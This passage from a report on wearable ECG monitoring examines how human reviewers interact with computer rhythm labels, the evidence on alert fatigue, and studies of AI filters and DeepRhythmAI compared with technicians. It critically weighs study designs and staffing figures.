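The one test described here found no clear benefit from having the software explain its conclusions, though an explanation might help a reviewer notice a bad reason. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians received predictions from a deliberately biased AI model. Their accuracy fell to 61.7% with the predictions alone and 63.9% with predictions and explanations, a difference that was not statistically significant. A small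 benefit remains possible, but explanations of the kind in that study would not make up for a biased model. In an accompanying editorial, the cardiologist Rohan Khera and colleagues warned that the time pressure many clinicians work under would probably make such errors worse.

### Confidence and the order of reading

A service might also ask reviewers how confident they are and send the doubtful strips to a second person, but confidence may be a poor guide to accuracy. In the Brno experiment, trainees rated their confidence from 1 to 10 for every ECG, and the ratings correlated only weakly with whether they were right. Wrong computer diagnoses lowered confidence by only about one point and weakened the correlation, from 0.256 to 0.198 among the cardiology trainees and from 0.190 to 0.151 among the others. The cardiology trainees were more confident than the others even when their reading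 was dangerously wrong.

A statistical model described in the conference talk used these ratings to predict whether a reading was correct. It was right for 62.8% of readings, compared with 58.1% for always guessing the more common outcome. A second reader who saw only the strips that the first reader doubted would therefore miss many of the errors.

These were the trainees' own ratings. The computer diagnoses came without a confidence score, so the experiment did not test whether showing one would have made the trainees more cautious.

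The trainees did well when they could choose from four computer diagnoses. Novotny and colleagues suggest that a list prevents people from fixing on one answer, and recommend that manufacturers offer several diagnoses. Their explanation is plausible, but one of the four diagnoses was always correct, which real software can't guarantee. A trainee who guessed at random would have been right a quarter of the time. The round with four diagnoses also came last for everyone, so the trainees had already seen every ECG twice. The list needs a fairer test before a monitoring service adopts it.

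The Brno experiment also leaves open whether reviewers should write down their own reading before seeing the software's. Half the trainees read each ECG unaided first, but they saw the computer's diagnosis four weeks later, when they had probably forgotten their own answer. The investigators varied the order only to keep the comparison fair. In *Impact of computer-interpreted ECGs on the accuracy of healthcare professionals*, Kashou, Noseworthy and colleagues (2023) likewise had 892 health professionals read ECGs first without and then with a computer report. A direct test would have reviewers write down their diagnosis of the rhythm, show them the label straight away, and compare their final answers with those of reviewers who saw the label from the start.

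### Agreement and rubber-stamping

A high approval rate, like the 99% agreement that iRhythm claims for its final reports, can come from accurate findings or careless approval. Suppose 95% of a service's flags are true, and a careful reviewer approves 95% of the true flags and 10% of the false ones, as in the earlier example. A second reviewer is equally accurate on the flags they read, but approves a random half without reading them.

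| What the reviewer does | Agreement on all flags | False flags approved |
|---|---|---|
| Reads every flag | 91% | 10% |
| Approves half unread | 95% | 55% |
| Approves all unread | 100% | 100% |

The second reviewer approves more than five times as many false alerts as the first. Their overall rates of agreement with the computer still differ by less than five percentage points, because only one alert in 20 is false. A manager could easily attribute that difference to easier strips or a software update.

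The Brno results have the same pattern. When the computer was correct, the cardiology trainees and the others were about equally accurate (p = 0.80). A hospital that compared the two groups only on those ECGs would have concluded that cardiology training made no difference.

The most direct evidence of rubber-stamping is a log entry showing that the reviewer approved the flag without opening the tracing. This works only if opening the tracing is a separate step. If the tracing appears on the same screen as the approval button, the log will record it as opened even when the reviewer never looked at it. In a laboratory, investigators can use eye tracking to see where a reader looks, as Grundgeiger, Dering and colleagues (2025) did in *Tell Me or Show Me*, an evaluation of diagnostic support for ECG reading. A monitoring centre is unlikely to do this for every shift.

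Reading time is easier to collect but harder to interpret. Someone who approves a 90-second strip within a second of seeing it can hardly have examined it. A five-second approval is harder to judge, because experienced readers recognise many rhythms almost at once, and Novotny and colleagues cite eye-tracking studies in which experts relied on such quick recognition. A long time doesn't prove careful reading, since the reviewer may have been on the phone. Comparing a reviewer's times on similar strips, for example at the beginning and end of a night shift, is more informative. If the times fall sharply and the approval rate rises, the reviewer has probably stopped reading some of the strips.

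The best test of whether the review works is how reviewers decide on flags that the service knows are false. With 20 such flags, the careful reviewer in the example would approve about two and the one who skips half would approve about 11, a gap unlikely to arise by chance. In ordinary work, a reviewer would have to go through about 400 flags to see 20 false ones, and someone else would have to identify them. This is a good reason to plant flags already known to be false.

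To find the cause of a wrong approval, the service needs to know whether the reviewer opened the strip and how the same reviewer reads it without the computer's label. If the reviewer never opened it, the service should look at workload and at how easily its screen lets reviewers approve a strip without reading it. If the reviewer studied the strip and gets it right when the label is hidden, the cause is probably automation bias, and hiding the label until the reviewer has written down a rhythm is worth trying. If the reviewer gets it wrong both times, the label probably didn't cause the error, and the reviewer needs more training, a longer recording or a second opinion.

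## Alert volume, fatigue and dismissed alerts

Alert fatigue is the usual explanation for why reviewers approve or dismiss alerts without reading them. According to this explanation, reviewers respond less well to true alerts because they receive many alerts and many of those are false. There is strong evidence that alerts are numerous and often false. There is much less evidence that staff respond worse to true alerts, because a study has to record both whether each alert was true and what staff did about it, and most studies record only one of these.

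### Rhythm alarms in intensive care

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues stored every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 patients in five intensive care units in San Francisco. In 31 days the monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms, most of them silent text messages. The 381,560 audible alarms came to 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

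Four nurse researchers then judged the 12,671 alarms in six audible rhythm types. They could see seven ECG leads and, for some patients, a continuous blood pressure tracing. They classed 88.8% of the alarms as false.

| Alarm | Number judged | Share false |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation | 158 | 32.3% |
| Asystole | 792 | 67.0% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | 3,861 | 86.8% |
| Pause | 2,239 | 87.7% |
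| Accelerated ventricular rhythm (a ventricular rhythm of 50 to 100 beats per minute) | 4,361 | 94.8% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (a ventricular rhythm of 50 beats per minute or slower) | 1,260 | 96.7% |

One patient, whose QRS complexes were very small in most leads, accounted for 45.2% of these alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

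Many of the true alarms required no treatment either. Of the 502 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, 334 came from one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. Only 12 of the other 168 were for episodes that lasted 30 seconds or longer. All 12 episodes were life-threatening, and they occurred in six patients. A nurse who ignored every ventricular tachycardia alarm could therefore have endangered a patient's life about once in every 300 alarms.

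Repeated alarms added greatly to the total. One patient with persistent atrial fibrillation set off 15,296 alarms for that rhythm and 15,433 more for a fast heart rate, because the patient's usual rate was just above the hospital's default limit. Changing two settings would have silenced most of these alarms.

Drew and colleagues measured alarms but did not record how staff responded to them, so the study does not measure fatigue, despite its title. Its false-alarm rate shouldn't be applied to wearables, because the monitors date from 2013, the patients were critically ill, and the software had to decide within seconds. In eight of the 51 false alarms for ventricular fibrillation, though, only one of the seven leads was free of the electrical noise that looked like the arrhythmia, which is worrying for single-lead wearables.

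Monitoring healthier patients can produce many alarms for little benefit. *Indication‐specific event rates among hospitalized patients undergoing continuous cardiac monitoring* cites a study of low-risk patients admitted to hospital with chest pain. Their monitors raised an average of 4.7 alarms an hour, and the findings changed treatment for only 0.2% of patients.

### Evidence that alarms change how staff respond

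The best-known evidence of harm is a death at a US hospital that the press reported in 2010. Drew and colleagues recount that monitors sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, and that nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue contributed to the death. This is plausible, but a single case can't show how often staff miss true alarms or whether they would miss fewer on a quieter unit.

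According to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, researchers generally accept that more alarms cause more fatigue, but there is no good evidence of how strong the relationship is. There is also no agreement on how to measure fatigue, though many studies use questionnaires. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* reports a survey of 70 nurses at a German university hospital. Nurses who worked more than eight days a month did not report significantly more fatigue than those who worked fewer (p = 0.32). The sample was small, and days worked per month is a crude measure of exposure to alarms.

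Questionnaires about fatigue can also miss people who have stopped paying attention to alerts. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some hospital staff said that useless alerts caused them little fatigue because they didn't rely on those alerts. A reviewer who dismisses every alert without reading it might likewise report little fatigue.

Studies of wearable sensors on hospital wards are somewhat closer to this report's setting, although the nurses respond to vital signs and do not approve ECG findings. In a scoping review, *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, 30 of the 48 studies that examined alerts reported mainly negative effects, 14 reported positive effects and four were mixed. Some nurses ignored alarms, including ones that could have signalled a patient's decline, and some wards switched alarms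 off after earlier bad experiences. This is good evidence that people change their behaviour when there are too many alarms, but the counts of positive and negative studies don't measure how many true alarms went unanswered.

### Drug-safety alerts

Articles on alert fatigue often say that clinicians override 49% to 96% of drug-safety alerts. The range comes from a 2006 review of prescribing software by van der Sijs and colleagues, cited in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017). Overrides still seem just as common. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, prescribers at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 drug-interaction alerts.

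These percentages include justified overrides, so they are not error rates. Ancker and colleagues point out that overrides are frequently justified because prescribers often have information about the patient that the software lacks, such as that the patient has taken the same two drugs together for years without trouble. An override rate of 90% could mean that prescribers ignore important warnings, that the software gives mostly useless ones, or both. The 2006 review also found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode, which doesn't fit well with the theory that volume causes fatigue.

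Ancker and colleagues tested two versions of the alert fatigue theory. In the first, cognitive overload, clinicians receive too much information to pick out what matters. In the second, desensitisation, they respond less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it. A hospital could reduce overload by removing uninformative alerts, but desensitisation might require it to retire old alerts or change how they look.

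The study covered 93 family physicians and 19 nurse practitioners at health centres in and around New York City between 2010 and mid-2013. They received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions or allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19.4% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts. Acceptance of drug alerts was so low that it had little room to fall, so the reminders give the clearer results:

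| Difference between clinicians | Difference in acceptance of reminders |
|---|---|
| 100 more patient visits a year | No significant difference |
| One more reminder per visit | 30% lower |
| Share of repeated reminders five percentage points higher | 10% lower |

Each estimate adjusts for the other factors. The percentages are relative, so a clinician who would otherwise accept 20% of reminders would accept 14% with one more reminder per visit. About a quarter of all reminders were repeats, meaning that the same clinician had already received the same reminder for the same patient that year.

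The investigators found little sign of desensitisation. They followed six newly introduced reminders, and acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of them. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and patients who came late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitisation, and in an earlier trial that the paper cites, physicians' response to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

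The workload finding is based on visits per year, which measure a clinician's total work but not how rushed a particular afternoon is. A physician with few visits may fit them into two rushed days a week. The study therefore doesn't show that a technician reads the last strip of a busy night as well as the first.

Clinicians may also override repeated alerts for reasons other than fatigue. If a patient has refused a vaccine, declining the second reminder is the right response. When clinicians had overridden the first drug alert in a series, they overrode 99.9% of the repeats, compared with 58.4% when they had accepted the first. They seem to have mostly stuck with their earlier decision, which is efficient if it was right. In ECG review, the same habit would be dangerous if a technician had wrongly dismissed the first strip of a real arrhythmia as noise.

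A better way to test for fatigue is to look only at alerts that warranted a response. Ancker and colleagues describe a study in which experts reviewed patients' charts to identify inappropriate overrides of drug-interaction alerts. The only factor linked to these overrides was the number of non-critical alerts that arrived at the same time. This is the most direct evidence here that unimportant alerts make people handle important ones worse. However, the finding is observational, and patients with many simultaneous alerts may just have been harder to treat.

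Drug alerts interrupt physicians who are trying to do something else, whereas reviewing ECG alerts is a technician's main job. Technicians may therefore resent alerts less, but they see far more of them in a row.

### Alerts from implanted heart devices

Remote monitoring of implanted devices is closer to wearable ECG review because someone has to review a recording and decide whether the rhythm is real. The workload depends heavily on the device. According to *Clinic Time Required for Remote and In-Person Management of Patients*, a patient with an implantable cardiac monitor sends an average of 36 to 39 transmissions a year, compared with four to six from a patient with a therapeutic device such as a pacemaker. Clinics spend 7.7 to 9.3 hours a year on each patient with a monitor and 1.6 to 2.4 hours on each patient with a therapeutic device.

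For the monitors, this works out to 12 to 16 minutes per transmission, including clinic visits. The two minutes per flag in the earlier example covered only reading the strip. Staff also have to write up the finding, contact the patient and deal with disconnected equipment.

False alerts are unevenly distributed among patients. In a study of implantable monitors reported by Cardiovascular Business, 55.6% of patients sent at least one false alert and 26.3% sent only false alerts. A reviewer who has seen ten false alerts from one of these patients will expect the eleventh to be false too. That is often a reasonable guess, but the patient received the monitor because a physician suspected a problem.

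Repeated true alerts can make up even more of the work. *Clinical practice of continuous rhythm monitoring after embolic stroke of undetermined source* followed 172 stroke patients with implanted monitors for a median of about three and a half years. Trained physicians reviewed all 29,180 episodes that the monitors sent. The alarms for suspected atrial fibrillation break down as follows:

| Type of alarm | Number | Share |
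|---|---|---|
| False, before any diagnosis of atrial fibrillation | 1,121 | 6.3% |
| Correct, and led to the diagnosis | 48 | 0.3% |
| After the diagnosis | 16,573 | 93.4% |

Only 6.3% of all alarms counted as false, but before a patient had a diagnosis, when an alarm could matter most, the physicians read about 23 false alarms for each one that led to a diagnosis. They used alarms after diagnosis to track how much atrial fibrillation a patient had and to adjust treatment, though a periodic summary could probably have served much of that purpose with far less reading.

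*Sane Approach to Optimizing the Workload in Remote Monitoring* (Sane, Jäntti and colleagues, 2025) describes the remote monitoring of 3,732 Helsinki University Hospital patients with pacemakers, defibrillators and similar devices. The study did not include implantable cardiac monitors. In 2023, staff assessed every alert and switched off those they considered clinically irrelevant for the patient, such as alerts for atrial fibrillation in someone already taking an anticoagulant. They judged 57% of the year's 2,306 alerts irrelevant.

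Between January and December, the alert rate fell by 44%, from 0.07 to 0.04 per device per month. Alerts that recurred within a month fell by 75%, while new ones fell by 17%, so most of the reduction came from fewer repeat alerts. Sane and colleagues linked none of the year's 173 patient deaths to a changed alert setting. This is reassuring, but one year is a short time to detect rare harm, and the study had no comparison group. The investigators also did not measure whether staff read the remaining alerts more accurately.

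A service can also reduce alerts by raising the threshold, but this is riskier because it removes first alerts as well as repeats. In *Impact of Emergent Physician Notifications from Mobile Cardiac Outpatient Telemetry*, the monitoring centre urgently notified physicians about pauses only if they lasted at least 10 seconds, although a patient can faint during a much shorter pause. The investigators chose this limit to keep notifications down and admit that it is probably longer than most clinicians would be comfortable with.

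### Staffing and response times

In a 2023 consensus statement, the Heart Rhythm Society and its partner organisations recommended at least three full-time staff, clinical and administrative, for every 1,000 patients on remote monitoring (Ferrick et al., *Practical Management of the Remote Device Clinic*).

The recommended figure of three full-time staff per 1,000 patients is partly an estimate. The committee combined measurements of staff time with the mix of devices in a large group of patients, about 16% of whom had an implantable monitor. This gave 1.61 staff per 1,000 patients in the United States and 1.34 in Europe. Raising the share of implantable monitors to 30% increased the figure to 2.3, which the committee rounded up to three to allow for other tasks, staff leave and possible weekend work. It classes the recommendation as reasonable and the evidence as limited.

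A clinic with 1,000 patients, all with implantable monitors, would need about 4.5 people rather than three, assuming 9.3 hours per patient per year and a 40-hour week with no holidays. Wearable services can't use either figure directly. A patch may send many events in two weeks and then none, so a service needs to count the patients wearing a device at any one time, not those enrolled over a year.

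The Helsinki clinic had far fewer staff. On an average day, three and a half nurses and half an electrophysiologist (a heart rhythm specialist) worked on remote monitoring, which is about one full-time person per 1,000 devices. They reviewed every alert on the same business day. But the clinic had already cut back its alerts, its figures exclude implantable monitors, and staff shortages delayed some routine reviews by a month. Its experience suggests that a clinic's staffing needs depend at least as much on its alert settings as on its number of patients.

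Ferrick and colleagues consider it reasonable to respond to high-priority alerts within one business day, so an alert that arrives on Friday evening could wait until the end of Monday. Most device clinics don't operate around the clock, and Ferrick and colleagues found no evidence that patients need an immediate response outside working hours. They also recommend telling patients that remote monitoring does not replace emergency services. A mobile telemetry centre that promises to phone about ventricular tachycardia at night needs a much shorter limit, and enough spare staff to meet it, because delays grow steeply as reviewers approach full capacity.

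The consensus statement also recommends that staff look at the recording before accepting any alert from an implantable monitor as an event that needs action, which is effectively an approval step. This step addresses false alerts but adds work, so the committee also advises setting alerts according to why the patient has the device and turning off those that no longer lead to any action. *Highlights from the 2023 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS expert consensus statement* (Varma, 2023) notes that a core set of high-priority alerts produced only about one alert per patient per year, and that a larger share of these called for action.

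Some large programmes look for the patients who generate the most work. Each month, the US *Veterans health administration national cardiac device surveillance program* identifies everyone who has sent more than seven transmissions in 30 days. In about half of these cases, the device sent them automatically, and staff adjust its alerts if appropriate. In the other half, the patient sent them, often perhaps out of worry. Changing the alert settings would not help these patients, and the local clinic contacts them instead.

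### Technicians who screen alarms for hospital staff

The closest test of people filtering heart alarms for other clinicians is Cantillon and colleagues' 2016 study of the Cleveland Clinic's off-site central monitoring unit, summarised in *Feasibility and Usability of Patch-based Continuous Cardiac Rhythm Monitoring*. Technicians watched the telemetry of hospital patients outside intensive care and notified hospital staff when they saw a problem. The hospital also adopted standard rules about which patients needed telemetry.

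The technicians gave accurate and early notice in 79% of the emergency-team calls assessed. In some cases they called the team directly, on their own judgement, because they expected a patient's heart or breathing to stop. Circulation returned in 93% of those patients. These results suggest that technicians who watch screens all day in another building can still recognise many emergencies in time.

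The results do not show how much the screening itself contributed. Patient outcomes improved, but the hospital introduced the technicians and the stricter rules together, so fewer unnecessary alarms from low-risk patients may have helped as much as the screening did. The 93% is hard to interpret without a comparison, because the technicians could call ahead only for patients whose decline was visible on the monitor. The summary also does not report how many true alarms the technicians wrongly held back, the most important number for an approval step.

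About 42% of the unit's notifications concerned problems such as a loose electrode or an interrupted signal. Nurses may well find these notifications tiresome, and filtering them out would reduce the nurses' workload. It would also leave some patients unmonitored, because a monitor doesn't work when its electrode is detached. Wearable services have the same problem, and there is usually no nurse nearby to reattach the electrode.

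### What this means for reviewers of wearable ECGs

None of the studies described here measured how the accuracy of wearable ECG reviewers changes as a shift goes on or a queue grows. Indirect evidence makes it likely that large numbers of false and repeated alerts lead some reviewers to dismiss true ones. That evidence isn't enough to set a specific limit, such as a maximum number of strips per hour, or to estimate how many arrhythmias reviewers miss because of fatigue.

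Reviewers could dismiss many true alerts if they adjust their effort to how often alerts turn out to be true. Ancker and colleagues mention this tendency, called probability matching, as a possible explanation for low response rates. In the earlier worked example, 28.6% of the software's flags were true. If the reviewer read a random 28.6% of the flags and dismissed the rest, the service would report about 53 of the 200 arrhythmias instead of 186. In the healthier group, where 3.8% of flags were true, it would on average report fewer than one of the 20 arrhythmias. Trained technicians whose job is to read every strip surely do better than this, but the calculation shows how false alerts could cause reviewers to miss real arrhythmias as well as waste their time.

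The planted strips suggested earlier for testing reviewers could also measure fatigue, if the monitoring centre planted both true and false alerts at different hours and workloads. If reviewers approve fewer of both late in a shift, they may have become more sceptical or started dismissing strips unread. If they approve fewer true alerts and more false ones, they have become worse at telling the two apart and need a break or a shorter queue, since asking them to be more or less cautious won't fix the problem.

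## Software that decides which recordings a person sees

A shorter queue would help tired reviewers, and software can shorten it in two ways. A filter can remove a device's alerts that look false before anyone reads them. An AI model can also analyze the whole recording and send the episodes that look important straight to a physician, with no technician in between. In both cases, nobody checks the recordings that the software rejects, so its safety depends on how many real arrhythmias are among them.

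### Filters for implanted monitors

Biotronik's SmartECG filter runs on the server that receives recordings from the company's implanted monitors. It labels most automatic recordings "true" or "false", and a clinic can skip those labelled false. Bisignani, Cheung and colleagues tested it on 61,517 stored recordings from 368 patients (*Implantable cardiac monitors*, 2024). It labelled 42.8% of them false. Skipping these would reduce the number left to read from 147 to 84 per patient per year.

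The investigators estimated the working time saved by timing nine reviewers at five hospitals, who read an average of 105 recordings an hour. At that pace, a year's review takes 83 minutes per patient without the filter and 48 minutes with it. But the pace varied greatly, and the two physicians in the group read only about 32 an hour. At their pace, the filter would save about two hours per patient instead of 35 minutes, though this figure is rough because they read just 95 recordings between them. The estimates leave out the time spent phoning patients. The investigators also assumed that the remaining recordings are as quick to read as the full set, although a larger share of them show a real arrhythmia.

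Three physicians judged a sample of 2,000 recordings to find out how many true alerts the filter removed:

| Type of alert | Share of all alerts removed | True alerts in the sample | True alerts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | 46.2% | 114 | 5 (4.4%) |
| Slow heartbeat | 28.6% | 279 | 6 (2.2%) |
| Fast heartbeat | 43.2% | 230 | 4 (1.7%) |
| Pause | 85.6% | 85 | 0 |

After adjusting for how common each type of alert was, Bisignani and colleagues estimate that the filter loses 2.6% of true alerts. If the sample's rates held for the whole dataset, the filter would have hidden about 540 true recordings, or 1.3 per patient per year. Many of these losses would do little harm, because the same arrhythmia often shows up again. The filter removed a true recording from 15 patients in the sample. For 12 of them, it kept another recording of the same type, made earlier or within three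 days. Two had no later recording of that type, so a clinic that didn't review the removed recordings might have missed the arrhythmia altogether.

Some of the five lost recordings of atrial fibrillation may not have shown atrial fibrillation. The first two physicians disagreed about 8.6% of the recordings in that group, compared with 1.4% of the others. Clinics can make the atrial fibrillation part of the filter stricter or more lenient, but the study tested only the middle setting. SmartECG doesn't filter recordings that patients trigger themselves, which is sensible because a normal tracing during a dizzy spell is useful.

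The ILR-ECG Analyzer, made by Implicity, filters alerts from other companies' implanted heart monitors. It combines measurements chosen by experts, such as the spacing of heartbeats, with a neural network. It labels an episode "normal rhythm" only if it finds no abnormality anywhere in the tracing. In *Improved diagnostic performance of insertable cardiac monitors by an artificial intelligence-based algorithm*, Crespin, Rosier and colleagues (2024) tested it on 879 episodes from 546 patients with older Medtronic implants. A committee of heart rhythm specialists judged 516 episodes abnormal, 283 normal (false positives) and 80 too distorted to interpret. The software removed 215 of the 283 normal episodes (76.0%) and kept 509 of the 516 abnormal ones (98.6%).

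The software would have cut the number of episodes a clinic had to read by about a quarter, not by 76%, because it labelled only 229 of the 879 episodes normal. Crespin and colleagues cite an earlier study that did not balance the types of episode and found a reduction of a third. They conclude that the software filters "nearly 100%" of false positives, which contradicts their own result.

The seven lost episodes were all difficult to interpret, and one committee member had initially read each of them as normal. Five were probable atrial tachycardia or fibrillation, one was a mild heart block and one showed brief pauses. The software kept all 90 episodes of asystole, all 58 of slow heartbeat and all 10 of ventricular tachycardia. Ten episodes are too few to be reassuring about such a dangerous rhythm, because a filter that wrongly removed a quarter of ventricular tachycardias on average would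 still keep all ten about one time in 18.

Both studies began with events that an implant had already flagged, so neither could count the arrhythmias the implant missed. Both papers also have authors from the company that makes the filter.

In July 2026, the FDA cleared a new version of the ILR-ECG Analyzer for implants from Abbott, Biotronik, Boston Scientific and Medtronic. Implicity describes it as a second layer that checks the alerts left after the manufacturer's own filter, and expected to start selling it in the United States within months. The company cites two 2026 conference abstracts for a reduction in false positives of "up to 76%", which is the best result rather than the typical one. A second filter may help less than the first, because the first has already removed the easiest false alerts. It also removes some true alerts. If one filter keeps 97.4% of true alerts and the next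 keeps 98.6%, about 96% reach the reviewer, assuming the filters' errors are independent.

### DeepRhythmAI and the technicians

Johnson and colleagues tested DeepRhythmAI, a model made by the Polish company Medicalgorithmics. It classifies every heartbeat in a recording that can last up to a month, without needing an earlier alert, and the physician would see only the episodes it selects.

The 14,606 patients in the study wore a two-lead ECG monitor for an average of 14 days in the United States between 2016 and 2019. The 167 certified technicians had already analysed the recordings in their ordinary work. They checked every event an older algorithm had detected, looked through the rest of each recording and chose episodes for the physician's report. For the study, DeepRhythmAI analysed the same raw recordings on its own.

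The investigators could not have more than 200,000 days of tracing re-read, so they took a sample. A program searched randomly chosen recordings for 34-second strips in which the model, the technicians or both had marked an arrhythmia. For each type of arrhythmia, it took at most one strip per patient from the model's findings and one from the technicians'. It stopped when it had 500 strips for each critical arrhythmia and 250 for each less serious one, or when it ran out of recordings. Seventeen panels of three experts, mostly cardiologists, then labelled every beat in 5,235 strips without knowing what the model or the technicians had found. The investigators used the number of recordings searched to scale the results up to the full group.

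A method counted as missing a diagnosis only if it overlooked every episode of that arrhythmia in the patient's recording. This definition is sensible because a patient with five of seven episodes detected would still receive the right diagnosis.

The sensitivities for critical arrhythmias given earlier, 98.6% for the model and 80.3% for the technicians, use this definition. The model missed 3.2 diagnoses per 1,000 patients and the technicians missed 44.3. But the model produced 12 false-positive events per 1,000 patient-days, compared with five for the technicians. At these rates, a clinic that orders 1,000 two-week recordings a year would receive about 168 false findings from the model or 70 from the technicians.

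The trade-off differs greatly between rhythms:

| Critical arrhythmia | Sensitivity: AI / technicians | PPV: AI / technicians |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular tachycardia, at least 10 seconds | 98.0% / 64.4% | 27.2% / 67.7% |
| Asystole, at least 3.5 seconds | 100% / 80.6% | 65.7% / 91.2% |
| Complete atrioventricular block | 96.4% / 52.6% | 51.2% / 76.3% |
| Atrial fibrillation, at least 30 seconds | 99.1% / 90.5% | 82.3% / 88.9% |
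| Supraventricular tachycardia, at least 30 seconds | 97.3% / 62.9% | 70.6% / 65.8% |

For ventricular tachycardia, these figures imply that about seven in every 1,000 patients had the arrhythmia. The model would detect nearly all seven and produce about 18 false findings, while the technicians would detect four or five and produce about two false findings. With the model, physicians would have to reject about seven more false findings for each additional patient found to have ventricular tachycardia. If a true alert does 50 times as much good as a false one does harm, as in the earlier example, the additional true findings would do far more good than the additional false ones would do harm.

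Part of the model's advantage may come from a lower threshold for raising an alert, which increases sensitivity and lowers PPV. A lower threshold can't explain the result for supraventricular tachycardia, where the model found far more cases with a PPV at least as good.

The word "critical" also covers rhythms of very different urgency. The paper's accuracy figures imply that about half of the technicians' missed diagnoses were supraventricular tachycardia and about a quarter were atrial fibrillation, both of which can usually wait if the patient feels well. The technicians missed ventricular tachycardia, asystole or complete atrioventricular block about 12 times per 1,000 patients, compared with less than once for the model. The headline ratio does not show this difference, which is the most impressive result in the study.

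That headline ratio has two versions. Lund University's *AI is better than humans at analysing long-term ECG recordings* reports 14 times fewer missed diagnoses with AI, while Johnson and colleagues write "17 times fewer" in a blog post about their study. Their paper gives both numbers, which differ in whether mistaking one critical arrhythmia for another counts as a missed diagnosis. If a technician labels a ventricular tachycardia as supraventricular, for example, the error is included in the ratio of 14. It is left out of the ratio of 17 because the physician would have received the strip anyway and could have corrected the label.

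| How the study counts mix-ups | AI misses per 1,000 patients | Technician misses per 1,000 patients | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As missed diagnoses | 3.2 | 44.3 | 14.1 |
| Not as missed diagnoses | 2.3 | 39.4 | 16.9 |

Ignoring the mix-ups makes the model look better in relative terms, but it shrinks the absolute gap from about 41 patients per 1,000 to 37. The absolute gap is the more useful figure for a clinic deciding whether to switch.

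### Is AI-only analysis safe?

Johnson and colleagues conclude that the model is accurate enough to replace technicians. They note that it exceeds a benchmark from blood tests for heart attacks, which requires a negative predictive value of 99% and a positive predictive value (PPV) of 70%. But the technicians also meet this benchmark, with 99.1% and 82.7%, so meeting it is no reason to replace them. A high negative predictive value is easy to reach when most patients have no critical arrhythmia. The model's average PPV of 71.3% only just passes, and its PPVs for ventricular tachycardia and complete atrioventricular block are far below 70%.

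The study also could not find arrhythmias that both methods missed, because the program selected strips only where at least one of them had marked something. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that it doesn't affect which method is better. They are right, but it could greatly affect the size of the difference. If both had missed diagnoses in another ten patients per 1,000, the totals would be 13.2 for the model and 54.3 for the other method, a ratio of about four instead of 14. Nobody knows the real number, but it is unlikely to be zero, given the shared errors described earlier.

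The comparison was retrospective, and the technicians worked with an older algorithm that classified beats by fixed features of their shape. Some of their misses may therefore reflect poor software. The technicians were 7.8 times as likely as the model to miss a diagnosis in recordings of one or two days, and 17.9 times as likely in those of eight days or more. Johnson and colleagues suggest time pressure and information overload as possible reasons for this increase. Both are plausible, but the study didn't measure either.

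Technicians can also work with newer software. The trial protocol *Active Monitoring for AtriaL FIbrillation (AMALFI)* describes how a deep-learning algorithm at iRhythm searches the recording and technicians review what it finds. The DeepRhythmAI study did not test anything like this, although it is the obvious alternative to removing the technicians. If technicians reviewed the model's findings and approved 95% of the true ones, sensitivity would be about 94%, still far above the 80.3% they achieved with the older algorithm. They could also reject many of the false ventricular tachycardias before a physician reads them.

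Other features of the study could have favoured the technicians or the model. The technicians knew each patient's age, sex and reason for monitoring, which the model did not have. The expert panels saw marks showing where the model had located each heartbeat, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. This effect was probably small, because the older algorithm had placed nearly all its marks in the same positions in the strips that the technicians missed.

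One of the Medicalgorithmics employees who co-wrote the paper helped with the statistical analysis, and the lead researcher has received consulting fees from the company. The steering group met without company staff, and the panels didn't know the source of each strip, which would have made it hard for them to favour the model. Still, a result this large needs confirmation by a team with no stake in the product.

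The biggest gap in the evidence is what physicians would do with the reports. The DeepRhythmAI study didn't have a cardiologist receive and correct them, although Johnson and colleagues cite that step in their blog post as the reason false positives are generally not dangerous. In the Brno experiment described earlier, cardiology trainees agreed with 30.7% of wrong computer diagnoses, so some false findings would probably lead to unnecessary tests or treatment. Jeff Healey, who helped lead the DeepRhythmAI study, told Lund University that the model must not identify too many harmless rhythms as serious, but the study didn't test how many of these errors physicians would tolerate.

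Physicians who see many false findings may also dismiss true ones. To cancel out the model's overall advantage in sensitivity, they would have to reject nearly one in five of its true findings while accepting all of the technicians'. That seems unlikely when there is one false finding in every six recordings. For ventricular tachycardia, they would have to reject even more, about one in three, but they would have some reason to distrust the model because nearly three quarters of its findings for this rhythm were false.

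The study is strong evidence that DeepRhythmAI finds arrhythmias that technicians working with older software overlook, but it does not establish that a clinic can safely do without technicians. That would require a study in which physicians receive the model's reports in ordinary practice and investigators record what the physicians do and what happens to the patients. The results may also differ for single-lead patches and watches, because the monitor in the study recorded two leads. Other models need their own tests. *A Review of the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology* notes that an earlier network matched cardiologists on its developers' test recordings, but that independent prospective testing in varied populations remains limited.

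### Sending only the uncertain recordings to a person

A service can also use the software's uncertainty to choose which recordings a person reviews. The software estimates the probability that each flag is a real arrhythmia, then discards flags below a lower threshold, releases those above an upper threshold without review, and sends the rest to a reviewer. The filters described above include a crude version of this. The ILR-ECG Analyzer labelled 31 episodes "unspecified abnormality" and left them for a person, and SmartECG occasionally returns "no evaluation possible".

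Suppose that a service receives 1,000 flags a week and uses thresholds of 10% and 95%. The reviewer approves 95% of true flags and 10% of false ones, as before:

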